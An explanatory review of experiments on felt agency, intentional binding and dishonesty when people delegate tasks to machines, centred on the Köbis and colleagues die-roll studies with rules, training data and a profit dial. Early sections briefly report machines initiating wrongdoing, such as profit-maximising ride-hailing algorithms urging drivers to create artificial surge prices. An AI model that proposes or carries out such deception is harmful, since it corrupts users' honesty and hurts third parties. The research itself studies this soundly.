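# Felt responsibility and dishonesty when people act through machines: the experiments and what they imply

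## What the experiments measure

People now hand software many tasks that once needed a human assistant, such as setting prices, choosing investments and screening job applicants. Because some of these tasks reward lying, psychologists and economists have asked whether people behave less honestly, and feel less responsible for the result, when they act through a machine. The research grew out of two older fields, one on how people experience control over their own movements and the other on when people cheat for money. The two fields use very different measures, and readers can easily mistake a result on one for a result on the other.

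In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report ten die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. Some participants had a small program report the rolls for them, and set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Someone who turned the dial all the way to profit collected the money from the program's false reports without ever entering a false number or telling the program to enter one.

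In the reverse case, a message on the screen suggests that the person report a six whatever the die shows, or instructs them to do so. The lie and the money are the same as with the dial, but now the person types a lie that the machine proposed. Köbis and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory, in which ride-hailing algorithms set to maximise profit urged drivers to move elsewhere to create surge prices artificially. The company was in the position of the person at the dial, and the drivers were in the position of the person reading the message.

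The *principal* is the person who gives a task to someone or something else, and the *go-between* is the human or machine that carries it out. In *machine delegation*, the go-between is a software system. Wrongdoing is *person-initiated* when the person wants it first, and *machine-initiated* when the machine first proposes or orders it. Far more experiments deal with person-initiated wrongdoing.

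### Agency, responsibility and blame

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of having caused an act and its effects. *Felt responsibility* is how responsible a person says or shows they feel for an outcome, and *judged responsibility* is how much responsibility or blame other people assign to them. The three can differ, although writers on machines often confuse them. A participant might feel fully in control of the dial but feel that they had almost no part in producing the ten reports that followed. The same participant might accept responsibility on a questionnaire for all ten reports, while an observer places little blame on them and blames the program's designer instead.

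The experiments measure how people feel and how they judge, but no rating can settle whether a participant is morally or legally responsible. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a review of how AI might corrupt human conduct, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) assume by default that humans always bear the ultimate responsibility for what an AI system does, whether as programmers, designers or users.

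The simplest way to measure felt agency is to ask people about it. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) gives a typical question: how much control did you feel you had over the motion of the object, from 1 to 7? Köbis and colleagues measured felt responsibility in the same way. After the die rolls, they used seven-point scales to ask participants how much control they had over the process and over the outcome, how responsible they felt for their choices in the task, and how guilty they felt about the bonus. It makes sense to ask about process and outcome separately, because the dial set the program's target total while the program randomly selected which rolls to alter. To measure judged responsibility, researchers describe an event to outsiders and ask them to assign blame. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff,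 2023) reviews experiments in which observers divide the blame for a crash between a partly automated car and its driver.

Ratings are direct and easy to collect, but participants have to look back on what they did and judge it. Wen and colleagues also warn that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to give each one a different rating, even when their experience was much the same. In cheating studies, people who have just lied for money may also have reasons to distort their ratings.

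### Intentional binding

Largely because of these weaknesses, agency researchers also use an indirect measure. People tend to perceive a voluntary act and its effect, such as a key press and the tone it triggers, as closer together in time than they were. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this tendency, called *intentional binding*, in 2002. The same experiment found that the gap seemed longer than it was when the movement was involuntary, as Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) recount in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*. Researchers therefore treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, although some psychologists doubt that binding tracks agency at all.

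*Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* (Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure for the original method, which uses a clock. The participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds, presses a key whenever they like, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. When the hand stops, they report where it was pointing when they pressed the key or, in a separate block of trials, when they heard the tone. Two further blocks provide baselines, because people misread the clock even when the press and tone occur separately. In one, the presses never cause a tone, and in the other, the computer plays tones unprompted. The error in each judgement is the perceived time minus the true time. The researcher subtracts the baseline error from the error made when a tone follows the press.

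Here is how the arithmetic goes for one participant, with invented numbers:

| Event judged | Error when it occurs alone | Error when the press causes the tone | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | −10 ms | +15 ms | +25 ms |
| Tone | +10 ms | −50 ms | −60 ms |

The perceived time of the press has moved 25 milliseconds towards the tone, and that of the tone has moved 60 milliseconds towards the press, which makes 85 milliseconds of binding. If the same person repeated the task with software helping to choose which key to press, and the shifts were +10 and −20 milliseconds, binding would drop to 30 milliseconds. The researcher would conclude that the help weakened the person's sense of agency.

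Real averages resemble the first set of invented ones. In the first experiment by Ivanof and colleagues, with 39 people and the standard clock, the perceived time of the press shifted about 27 milliseconds later and that of the tone about 60 milliseconds earlier. The standard deviations were 36 and 83 milliseconds, so people differed by more than the average effect. The measure needs many trials and is informative mainly about averages. Across the five experiments, binding also grew as the clock ran faster, so it is unwise to compare raw milliseconds from laboratories with different clocks.

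A simpler method, *interval estimation*, uses no clock. The participant estimates how long the gap between press and tone lasted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true gap is 250 milliseconds both times, and someone estimates 170 after their own press and 240 after a press by the computer. The 70-millisecond difference is the evidence of binding. According to Wen and colleagues, this method is easier on participants and works for continuous activities, but it cannot show whether the perceived time of the act shifted, that of the effect, or both.

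Intentional binding occurs only over very short delays. Limerick and colleagues report that it breaks down in a simple key-press task once the delay passes 650 milliseconds, though a flight-simulator experiment still found it at 2,250. Someone who sets a dial and learns about the bonus minutes later is well outside that range. Binding can therefore provide some evidence about pressing a button that starts a machine, but very little direct evidence about delegating an afternoon's work to software. The findings bear on delegation only if a weaker momentary feeling of control also weakens felt responsibility, and weaker felt responsibility changes what people do.

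### The die-roll task

Economists study dishonesty by giving people a chance to lie for money. In the version that Köbis and colleagues used, a participant sees a die roll, reports a number, and earns that number in US cents. A fair die averages 3.5, so ten honest reports earn 35 cents on average. Reporting ten sixes earns 60 cents, so a person can expect to gain at most about 25 cents by lying.

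All participants saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. Reporting every roll correctly counted as honesty, reporting all sixes as *full cheating*, and reporting any other total above 35 as *partial cheating*. On the dial, the accuracy end counted as honesty, the profit end as full cheating, and the five notches between them as partial cheating. That middle category is coarse because it includes both a small step away from accuracy and a setting one notch short of maximum profit, but the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls on a continuous scale.

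Someone who cared only about money would take the 60 cents. Many people don't, and the usual explanation is *moral cost*, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. This discomfort may be lower when people have *deniability*, the ability to say, to themselves or to others, that they never asked for the wrong act. A principal who sets the dial has plenty of deniability, but one whose interface requires writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" has hardly any.

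In older versions of the task, people roll the die in private, and the researcher can estimate how much a group lied without knowing who did. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, gave 279 public transport passengers in Lyon a die with three colours worth €0, €3 and €5. Each colour should come up a third of the time, but only 11% of the passengers reported the worthless one. Assuming nobody lied to their own disadvantage, about a third of the people who rolled that colour admitted it and the rest lied. Köbis and colleagues instead showed the roll on a screen, which let them check each report against the actual roll. But people tend to be more honest when the roll is not fully private, so cheating rates from the two versions are not directly comparable.

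The Lyon experiment is good evidence that lying over a few cents or euros helps predict fare-dodging. Dai and colleagues recruited most of their passengers as they got off trams and buses, and at the end offered a free day pass in exchange for a validated ticket, which showed who had paid. Of those without a ticket, 64% had reported the best colour, against 46% of ticket holders and the 33% expected by chance. By the same arithmetic as before, about 18% of the ticketless passengers were fully honest in the die task, compared with 40% of the ticket holders. But plenty of ticket holders also lied about the die, so the task would be a poor way to identify an individual fare-dodger.

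The Lyon researchers also recruited 35 people who had just paid a fine for travelling without a ticket, and these people reported their rolls about as honestly as the ticket holders did. Behaviour in the task evidently depends on what has just happened to a person as well as on what the person is generally like. Passengers who had no ticket but denied ever dodging fares lied freely about the private die. But in a second game, about buying tickets for an imaginary bus, the experimenters could see every choice, and these passengers cheated no more than ticket holders who also denied ever dodging fares. People who care about their image may therefore look more honest than they are in any version of the task where someone can check, including the on-screen die.

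Most other evidence also links cheating in such tasks to misconduct elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite work connecting laboratory cheating with misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, and Dai and colleagues cite a study in India in which nurses who reported luckier rolls were absent from work more often. In at least one experiment with students, however, cheating in a laboratory game did not reliably predict who would later over-claim their pay. These comparisons all concern people who lied unaided. They support using the task to measure willingness to tell small lies for money, but they do not show whether cheating through a dial predicts cheating through real software.

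### Who starts it, and who does it

A dial is only one way a machine can affect someone's conduct. In a 2021 review, Köbis and colleagues describe four roles that machines can play. A *role model* displays behaviour that people may copy, as when traders imitate manipulative strategies that actually come from trading algorithms. An *advisor* recommends a course of action, as when software analyses recorded sales calls and coaches the sales staff. A *partner* acts together with a person for a shared benefit, and a *delegate* carries out a task on the person's behalf. Köbis and colleagues call role models and advisors influencers, because they affect what people think is acceptable, and partners and delegates enablers, because they help people act on preferences they already have. They worry more about enablers, but acknowledge that much of what they write about partners is speculation. They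 also describe the roles as archetypes that can overlap and blend into one another.

The person at the dial is using the machine as a delegate, and it is usually the person who starts the wrongdoing. For the person who reads "report a six", the machine is more like an advisor, and the machine starts the wrongdoing. When the machine is a partner, either side could start it. Which side does probably matters. Köbis and colleagues note that people find it easier to deflect blame for something they did not start, and much easier to accept a bribe than to demand one.

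People have a different excuse in each case. The person at the dial can say they never asked for a lie, while the person following the message typed the number themselves but can say the lie wasn't their idea. Evidence that people use the first excuse is at best indirect evidence that they would use the second.

Researchers have offered three main accounts of how acting through a machine affects people. The first is that people feel less as if they have acted themselves, and so feel less responsible. The second is that people cheat more when they can give a vague instruction, which gives them deniability by sparing them from spelling out the dishonest part. The 2025 delegation experiments are the main evidence for this account. The third is that acting through a machine can have the opposite effect and make people fairer, because they have to settle on a rule in advance instead of reacting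 to each temptation.

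## The view that machines weaken the feeling of having acted

People feel most strongly that an act is their own when they choose it, carry it out themselves and can predict its effect. A machine that helps usually takes over some of the choosing and carrying out, and may do so in ways the person can't foresee. On this view, that is why people feel less responsible when they act through a machine.

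Experiments on very simple acts support this. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* (Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people pressed a left key for the letter S and a right key for H, and each press made a colour appear. When the letters on either side of the target matched the other key, people took longer to choose and felt less control over the colour. Carrying out the act matters too, as the binding experiments with involuntary movements showed. When a tone arrives later than people expect, they tend to attribute it to something else, even though their own press caused it.

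The usual explanation for the role of prediction is the *comparator model*. Before a movement starts, the brain issues a motor command and uses a copy of that command to predict the movement's effects. It then compares the prediction with the actual feedback. A close match produces the feeling "I did that", and the feeling weakens as the mismatch grows. A car with steering assistance moves slightly differently from what the driver's commands would predict, so the model implies that the driver feels somewhat less agency.

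The model is less good at explaining events outside the body. Wen and colleagues point out that people can feel they control someone else's movements if they hear instructions describing those movements just beforehand, even though they issued no motor command. Wen and colleagues think the feeling of control in a car may depend most on a higher-level comparison between what the vehicle does and what the driver wanted it to do. If so, a machine that reliably does what people want might do little to weaken the feeling of having acted.

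### Handing over one step at a time

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) varied how much of an action a machine performed. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none particularly skilled at controlling aircraft, watched a simulated aircraft follow its flight path. Occasionally another aircraft appeared in the way, and the system marked it with a red circle. Avoiding it took three steps: picking a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. The four conditions differed in how many of these steps the participant performed.

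| Condition | Picks the heading | Sets the wheel | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A message about whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect. Participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds, and shorter estimates counted as stronger binding. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

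Each increase in automation lengthened the estimates and lowered the ratings. With other sources of variation set aside, the level of automation accounted for 69% of the remaining variance in the estimates and 79% in the ratings.

In three of the four conditions, the participant pressed the same button, and nothing happened until they did. They still felt less like the cause when the machine had picked the heading, and even less when it had also set the wheel. People who approve a plan that software has drawn up are in much the same position, so the experiment gives some reason to expect that requiring them to click "approve" won't make them feel like the plan's author.

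Thirteen people is a small sample, although each went through all four conditions. Participants also mostly felt less control when they actually had less, so their loss of felt agency wasn't an illusion created by the machine.

The estimates are harder to interpret. Automation made no significant difference to them at the 750-millisecond delay, and the whole effect came from the two longer delays. This is the reverse of the pattern in simple key-press tasks. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the time window in which people bind acts to effects depends on the task. They also report that estimates and ratings correlated strongly within each person, averaging −0.84 (negative because long estimates mean weak binding). But each person's correlation rests on only four pairs of numbers, and both measures changed steadily as automation rose. Almost any two measures that changed this way would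 correlate strongly, so the figure is poor evidence that binding and ratings measure the same feeling.

Two other experiments, which Limerick and colleagues review, tested help with movement alone. In the first, Coyle and colleagues had people click on targets with a mouse while the computer steered the pointer towards the target to varying degrees. Binding persisted with mild help, even though participants noticed the help, but dropped significantly at medium and high levels. So felt agency may not fall in proportion to the help, and people may accept a fair amount before they stop feeling that the act is theirs.

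In the second, Kumar and Srinivasan gave people low, medium or full control over a joystick. Binding weakened as control fell, much as in the aircraft task, but only when participants missed the target. This fits the suggestion by Wen and colleagues that reaching the goal can make up for a loss of control over the details. It also makes the view harder to apply to cheating, because someone who sets a program to maximise profit, and gets the maximum, has reached their goal.

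### A computer as a partner

In these experiments the machine did part of the participant's job. In *Sense of agency in joint action*, Obhi and Hall (2011) tested what happens when the machine is a separate partner that might have caused the effect. Participants tapped a touchpad whenever they liked, and a tone followed. The partner, either another person or a computer, was behind a curtain, and participants thought it could trigger the tone too, but their own tap caused every tone. After each trial, participants received made-up feedback on whether they or the partner had caused the tone, and when asked who had caused it, they repeated the feedback. Obhi and Hall measured binding with the usual clock.

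With a human partner, binding occurred whether participants thought they or the other person had caused the tone. With a computer partner, it did not occur, even when participants had just tapped the pad and believed they had caused the tone.

Because the tap and the tone were the same throughout, the difference must have come from what participants thought about their partner, not from the machine doing some of the work. Obhi and Hall propose that people automatically form a sense of "we" when they act with another person, but not with a computer, and that this sense covers the partner's acts as well as their own. In a companion experiment with pairs of people, only the person who started the joint action reported feeling responsible for it, but both showed binding.

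A missing "we" would explain why participants didn't bind tones that they attributed to the computer, but not why they stopped binding tones that they attributed to themselves. Simply using a computer can't explain it either, because in most binding experiments people press a key on a computer and hear a tone from the same computer, and binding occurs. Obhi and Hall speculate that working with a computer partner leads people to believe unconsciously that they have no control over the task.

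Sahaï and colleagues describe another conflicting result, from Desantis and colleagues, who led participants to believe that another person had triggered a tone when the participants had done it themselves. This belief reduced binding, but in another laboratory it made no difference.

### Why a computer partner might be different

Sahaï and colleagues looked for the cause in how people keep track of a partner's actions. Their experiment, published in full in 2019, had fifteen participants and used the *Simon effect*, in which people respond faster when a target appears on the same side as the key they have to press. If someone must press a right-hand key for green circles and a left-hand key for red ones, a green circle on the left slows them down because its position prompts the left-hand response. The effect vanishes when the person responds only to the green circles and nobody responds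 to the red ones, since the person has only one response in mind. It comes back when someone else sits beside them and responds to the red circles, as if the first person were now keeping both responses in mind.

The effect didn't come back when a computer handled the red circles. The participants also estimated the delay between the computer's response and a tone that followed it by 400, 900 or 1,400 milliseconds. Their estimates were much the same whether they shared the task with the computer or only watched it. But with a human partner, they showed signs of agency over the partner's acts. Sahaï and colleagues conclude that people represent a human partner's actions as they do their own, but don't do this for an ordinary computer.

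They offer two reasons, which could both be right. One is that people predict another person's movements by simulating them with their own motor system, and a computer makes no movement to simulate. In an experiment by Wohlschläger and colleagues, people watched a lever go down either by itself or under someone's hand, and judged when it had moved. Their judgements differed between the two cases. Putting a rubber glove on the self-moving lever reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

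The other reason is that believing the partner is a machine is enough to weaken the feeling of having acted. Stenzel and colleagues sat people next to a humanoid robot for a shared Simon task. They described the same robot to some participants as an intelligent, active agent and to others as a machine that followed fixed rules. The Simon effect appeared only with the first description. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues, in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, found something similar for binding with a simple toy robot that looked nothing like a person. Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal binding is enhanced in social contexts*, found that binding was also stronger when people believed they were interacting with a human rather than a computer.

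But people's beliefs about their partner can't fully explain the effect. In a 2019 experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues, people shared control of a physical device with either a human or a simple robotic partner. Many of them took the robot for a human, yet binding was still stronger with the real human. The way the partner moved must have mattered, even though participants couldn't identify what was different.

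A simpler explanation is that computer partners in these experiments were harder to predict. Predictability affects binding even when no machine is involved. When people watch someone else press a lever, some experiments find binding and others don't. Engbert and colleagues attribute the positive results to designs with a single fixed delay, which observers can easily learn. The robot in the 2019 experiment sometimes started a movement and sometimes gave way, so its partner may have had trouble predicting when the action would happen. If this explanation is right, a machine that behaves regularly should not reduce binding.

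### A computer that pulls your hand

Woolford and Suzuki (2026) built such a machine for *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*. They recruited 23 pairs of students and gave each student a motorised arm that moved a cursor on a screen. The students pressed one of two virtual buttons, heard a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later and estimated the delay. In some blocks each student controlled a cursor alone. In others the two students shared one cursor, placed midway between their two positions, and each could feel the arm pulling towards the other's hand. In the remaining blocks a computer took the partner's place. It picked a button at random and never changed course, so the motors in effect pulled the student's hand through the press.

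At the end, the students rated on a scale from −3 to +3 whether they had felt that they were intentionally pressing the button. The average was 2.57 alone, 0.24 with a human partner and −2.24 with the computer. If binding tracked that feeling, it should have been much weaker with the computer. It wasn't. Averaged over the three delays, the students estimated 495 milliseconds alone, 488 with the computer and 518 with another person, and these differences were well within chance. (Five students had not reliably told short delays from long ones, so the analysis covered 41.)

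In the human pairs, though, binding did vary with the ratings. The 22 students who felt that they had pressed the button intentionally showed clearly stronger binding than the 19 who didn't. The difference probably arose from who led the movement. Recordings showed that one partner consistently moved first in 17 of the 22 pairs for which Woolford and Suzuki report this. These leaders tended to report more agency than their followers and also showed stronger binding. With the computer, everyone was a follower and all but two students gave a negative rating, so the same comparison wasn't possible.

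Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mostly reflects how well people can predict the action and its effect. The computer took away nearly all of the student's choice, but it moved smoothly and regularly, so the student could easily anticipate when the press would come. A human follower had to react to a partner who might hesitate or change direction.

This is a serious problem for the belief explanation, because the students knew when they were working with a computer, but it doesn't refute Obhi and Hall. Woolford and Suzuki left out a condition in which nobody acted because they thought such baselines confuse agency with other effects of moving. Without that condition, their results show that binding was similar in the three conditions, but not how strong it was. Students who let the computer lead may also have felt that they were choosing to follow it.

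The aircraft experiment is also hard to explain by predictability. In the three conditions where participants pressed the button themselves, they knew when they were pressing it, and the same delays followed in all three. Yet they estimated longer delays as the machine took over more of the steps before the press. Choosing seems to have mattered in this experiment but not for the students with motorised arms.

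It remains unclear whether making a machine more like a person would reduce the loss of agency. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a Simon task with a human, a bare servomotor or a full humanoid robot. Burke (2024), in *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, describes the loss of agency as sharp with the servomotor and smaller with the humanoid, but Woolford and Suzuki cite the same experiment as evidence that human-like traits have not significantly affected binding.

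### Anyone who might step in

In the experiments described so far, the partner or machine usually had some share in the act. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) studied a case in which the partner merely could have acted. Participants watched a circle grow on their screen and pressed a key to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red before it was stopped, they lost the maximum. They worked alone in some blocks and in others with "Bobby", an artificial partner with a smiling face for an avatar, who could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to stop the circle on 30% of trials, and only once it had passed 80% of its full size.

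A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and after a delay the circle changed colour. Participants reproduced the delay by holding down the space bar, then rated their control from 1 to 100. The analysis covered only the trials on which participants had stopped the circle themselves, without help. A ratio of reproduced to true delay below 1 counts as binding.

| Experiment and condition | Control rating | Reproduced delay ÷ true delay |
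|---|---|---|
| First (123 people): alone | 68.7 | 0.98 |
| First: Bobby could act | 63.5 | 0.91 |
| Second (102 people): alone | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Second: Bobby only watched | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Second: Bobby could act | 62.0 | 0.84 |

Participants felt less in control when Bobby could act, but their binding was stronger. When Bobby could only watch, neither measure differed significantly from when participants worked alone.

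Le and colleagues attribute the drop in ratings to the extra decision that a partner creates. A person working alone only has to decide when to press, but a person working with Bobby also has to consider whether Bobby will do it. That makes the choice less fluent, and people feel less control over choices that don't come easily. They suggest that binding was stronger because pressing the key was more of a free choice when participants could have left the job to Bobby. Mental effort is an unlikely cause, because in earlier work a heavier mental load weakened binding. For the same reason, effort is unlikely to explain the result of the aircraft experiment, where binding was strongest when participants had the most to do.

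Across the two experiments, the evidence for lower ratings was overwhelming, but the evidence for stronger binding only just reached the level that researchers conventionally count as support. In the second experiment, binding with Bobby acting also didn't differ significantly from binding with Bobby watching, so it's uncertain whether his ability to act strengthened binding.

Even so, the two measures often disagree. Control ratings fell with machine involvement in the aircraft task, with the motorised arms and with Bobby, but binding fell only in the aircraft task. It stayed level with the motorised arms and rose with Bobby. The argument that machines weaken the feeling of having acted should therefore rest mainly on what people report, despite the known faults of ratings. The newer experiments make it hard to maintain that the loss extends beyond people's opinions about their own control,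 as the early binding results, particularly Obhi and Hall's, seemed to prove.

Human partners also lower the ratings, which raises a different difficulty. Beyer and colleagues found in 2017 that people who stopped a ball from rolling off a slope felt less control when another person could also have stopped it. Burke repeated the task online in three experiments, and almost the only difference between them was how he described the partner. In every case a program controlled the partner's behaviour. The ratings again come only from trials on which the participant acted.

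| Partner as described | Participants | Control alone | Control with partner | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 33 | 78.7 | 61.7 | 17.0 |
| A robotic agent with desires and feelings | 31 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 15.2 |
| A pre-programmed computer with no goals | 30 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 16.3 |

The three falls are nearly the same size, and the type of partner made no significant difference. Burke warns that groups of about 30 may be too small to reveal one, so the study could well have missed a modest difference. Still, nothing here suggests that a machine is worse than a person. The effect may not extend to every machine. In 2020, Ciardo and colleagues found that a small robot with facial expressions reduced people's ratings, but a mechanical pump that could do the same job did not. They concluded that ratings fall only when people see the partner as having intentions. But ratings also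 fell with Burke's computer, which his participants knew had no goals, so some other feature of the pump may explain the result.

Felt control in these tasks probably falls because someone or something else might do the job instead. Psychologists have long described the same pattern among bystanders at an emergency, who each feel less responsible because others could help. In a further experiment, Burke found that ratings also fell when people played for their partner's points instead of their own. In another, the partner effect persisted when the outcomes were morally significant.

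Delegation differs from all of these tasks in how certain people are about who will act. Bobby and the participant could each stop the circle, and the participant never knew who would stop it first, whereas a principal who hands the reporting of ten die rolls to a program knows that the program will report them all. The aircraft task, in which people gave up one step after another, is a closer model of delegation, but it had no condition in which a human colleague took over the same steps.

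## The view that machines let people leave the dishonest part unsaid

According to the deniability argument, people cheat more when they control a machine with a dial because they never have to ask for a lie, whether or not they also feel less in control.

Köbis and colleagues reason that writing an explicit rule for a machine should feel about as wrong as telling the lie oneself. Giving it a goal or a set of examples should feel less wrong, because this leaves the method to the machine. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

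If the argument is right, people should be about as honest when they write explicit rules as when they report the rolls themselves, and less honest when they choose training data or turn a dial. They should also be more willing to delegate when the interface is vague. Köbis and colleagues predicted all of this, but found only that people were less honest with training data and the dial.

### Choosing not to look

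The idea that people use uncertainty as cover comes from research unrelated to AI. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a version of the *dictator game*, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money each of two players gets. The dictator could take $6 and leave the other player $1, or choose $5 each. About three-quarters chose $5 each.

In a second version, a coin toss decided whether the other person's payments were swapped. If they were, taking the $6 gave the other person $5, and taking the $5 left them with $1. Dictators could click a button to find out for free which case applied. Anyone who cared how much the other person got had a good reason to click, but *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. When the two people's interests conflicted, 37% of dictators made the fair choice,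 half the rate when all the payments were shown. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves.

Clicking a button takes some effort, though, and people often judge a harmful act more harshly than a harmful failure to act, so either could explain the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both explanations by making dictators open one of two folders, one that revealed the other person's payments and one that didn't. Fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment had only 27 dictators, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

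Later studies found the same behaviour in most places, but at very different rates. In *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua (2025) combined 14 studies and found that 45% of 3,332 participants had stayed ignorant, with rates in single studies ranging from 16% to 73%. Some of those who stayed ignorant may not have been paying attention. The rate also depends heavily on what people have to do to stay ignorant. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to be informed. This dropped to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when staying ignorant took the more active choice. People seem much more willing to use an excuse they already have than to seek one out.

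Spiekermann offers a more charitable reading, in which some people sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they don't know what their choice will do, and so aren't evading a norm they accept. Similarly, someone setting the dial might honestly believe that asking a program for profit isn't lying.

The dial also differs from the dictator game in what people know. A dictator who doesn't click doesn't know whether the other person will lose out, but someone who sets a die-reporting program to maximise profit can easily work out that the extra money has to come from false reports. The dial mostly lets people avoid saying something, so the older experiments, which are about people avoiding knowledge, only partly support this explanation.

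### Four ways to report ten rolls

For Study 1, Köbis and colleagues recruited 597 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to four conditions. In the control condition, 152 people reported their ten rolls themselves. Another 142 used a form to specify what number the program should report for each of the six faces of the die.

Another 150 people trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples. In one set the reports always matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes higher, and in the last they were always six. Each set listed ten rolls but only five reports, because the researchers wanted to recreate the uncertainty of delegating and because programmers rarely read all of their data. The remaining 153 set the dial.

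Except in the control condition, the researchers classified people by what they asked the machine to do. Someone writing rules counted as honest if all six rules matched the die, as a full cheat if all six said to report a six, and as a partial cheat if the rules inflated the total in some other way. People who chose training data were classified by the examples they picked. Judging people by their requests made sense because the programs were partly random, and even the one trained only on sixes didn't always report a six.

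Study 2 had 801 participants and the same four conditions, except that people offered a program could report the rolls themselves instead. The Study 2 figures below for rules, training data and the dial cover only people who chose the program. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Way of reporting | Honest, both studies | Range in Study 1 | Range in Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
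| Writing explicit rules | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training data | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting the dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

These differences are far too large to be chance, and they were nearly the same both times they were measured. Full cheating, as opposed to partial, was also more common with training data and the dial than in the other two conditions. It is still unclear how much of the fall in honesty is due to deniability.

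### When people had to spell it out

According to the deniability argument, people who write explicit rules should cheat about as often as people who report the rolls themselves. Yet about a quarter of those who wrote rules cheated, compared with about 5% of those who reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues say they had not anticipated this.

Honesty fell by 80 percentage points between self-reporting and the dial, but 20 points of that drop came before the instructions became vague. Deniability could therefore explain at most the other 60.

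Rahwan thinks handing over the task is itself a buffer. In the institute's interview, she compares shoplifting in person with sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item. Her explanation is a reasonable guess, but it draws on the other view, that people feel less as if they have acted, rather than on what they leave unsaid.

Other possible explanations don't involve the machine. To collect the full amount, someone reporting their own rolls must repeatedly lie about a number they have just seen, such as typing a 6 after a 1, while someone writing rules fills in one form about rolls in general. The form may also encourage dishonesty, since asking what to report when the die shows 1 suggests that more than one answer is acceptable. The control group was unusually honest, perhaps because the rolls appeared on a screen where the researchers could check them. With a private die, the difference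 in honesty between reporting and writing rules might be smaller.

In Study 1, everyone who set a rule in advance also had a machine carry it out, so the study can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the machine. It would have helped to have another condition in which people wrote a rule and then applied it to the rolls by hand. If they had cheated as much as the people who gave their rules to a program, the cause would be the rule rather than the machine. The result also fits poorly with the view that people become fairer when they have to settle on a rule beforehand, because here they became less honest.

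### What counts as cheating on a dial

The dial condition produced the most striking result, but its scoring is also the most debatable. Only the accuracy end of the dial counts as honest, so the roughly 85% counted as cheats include anyone who set it even one notch away.

Many people chose a setting between full honesty and full cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, so the other half to two-thirds chose the middle notches. Some of them surely wanted a modest amount of cheating. Others may have treated the middle of the scale as the safe answer, as people often do on questionnaires, or may not have thought about it much. Someone who set the dial at random would land on the honest end one time in seven, or 14% of the time, and about 15% of people actually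 chose it.

This problem is milder when people choose training data, since one of the three options was honest and about half of the participants picked it. It almost disappears when people report for themselves, because someone who isn't thinking will usually just copy the number on the screen. So indifferent people behave honestly when they report for themselves but appear to cheat when they set a dial.

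Köbis and colleagues have three replies to worries about the interfaces. One is that they repeated the dial experiment with the ends relabelled "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results held. This answers the complaint that accuracy and profit aren't obviously opposites, and that someone might therefore have hoped a middle setting would deliver some of each. But the new labels don't mention dishonesty either, and the scale still has seven points.

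Their analysis of the reported rolls, which gave the same main findings, is the best reply to the scoring objection, because it counts a small step as a small amount of cheating. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a continuous measure would still show plenty of cheating if people set the dial without any thought. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025), which reports a later experiment with the same kind of dial, lists the program's target total at each setting: 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60. A person who set the dial at random would average nearly 48, against 35 for honest reporting. Participants who saw the usual labels averaged 51.

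There is better evidence that people chose their settings on purpose. Under the usual labels, 31% of participants in the later experiment chose the extreme profit setting and 11% chose the extreme accuracy setting, whereas random choices would put 14% at each. When asked to explain their choices, participants wrote about wanting the largest bonus, valuing honesty more than money, or trying to balance the two.

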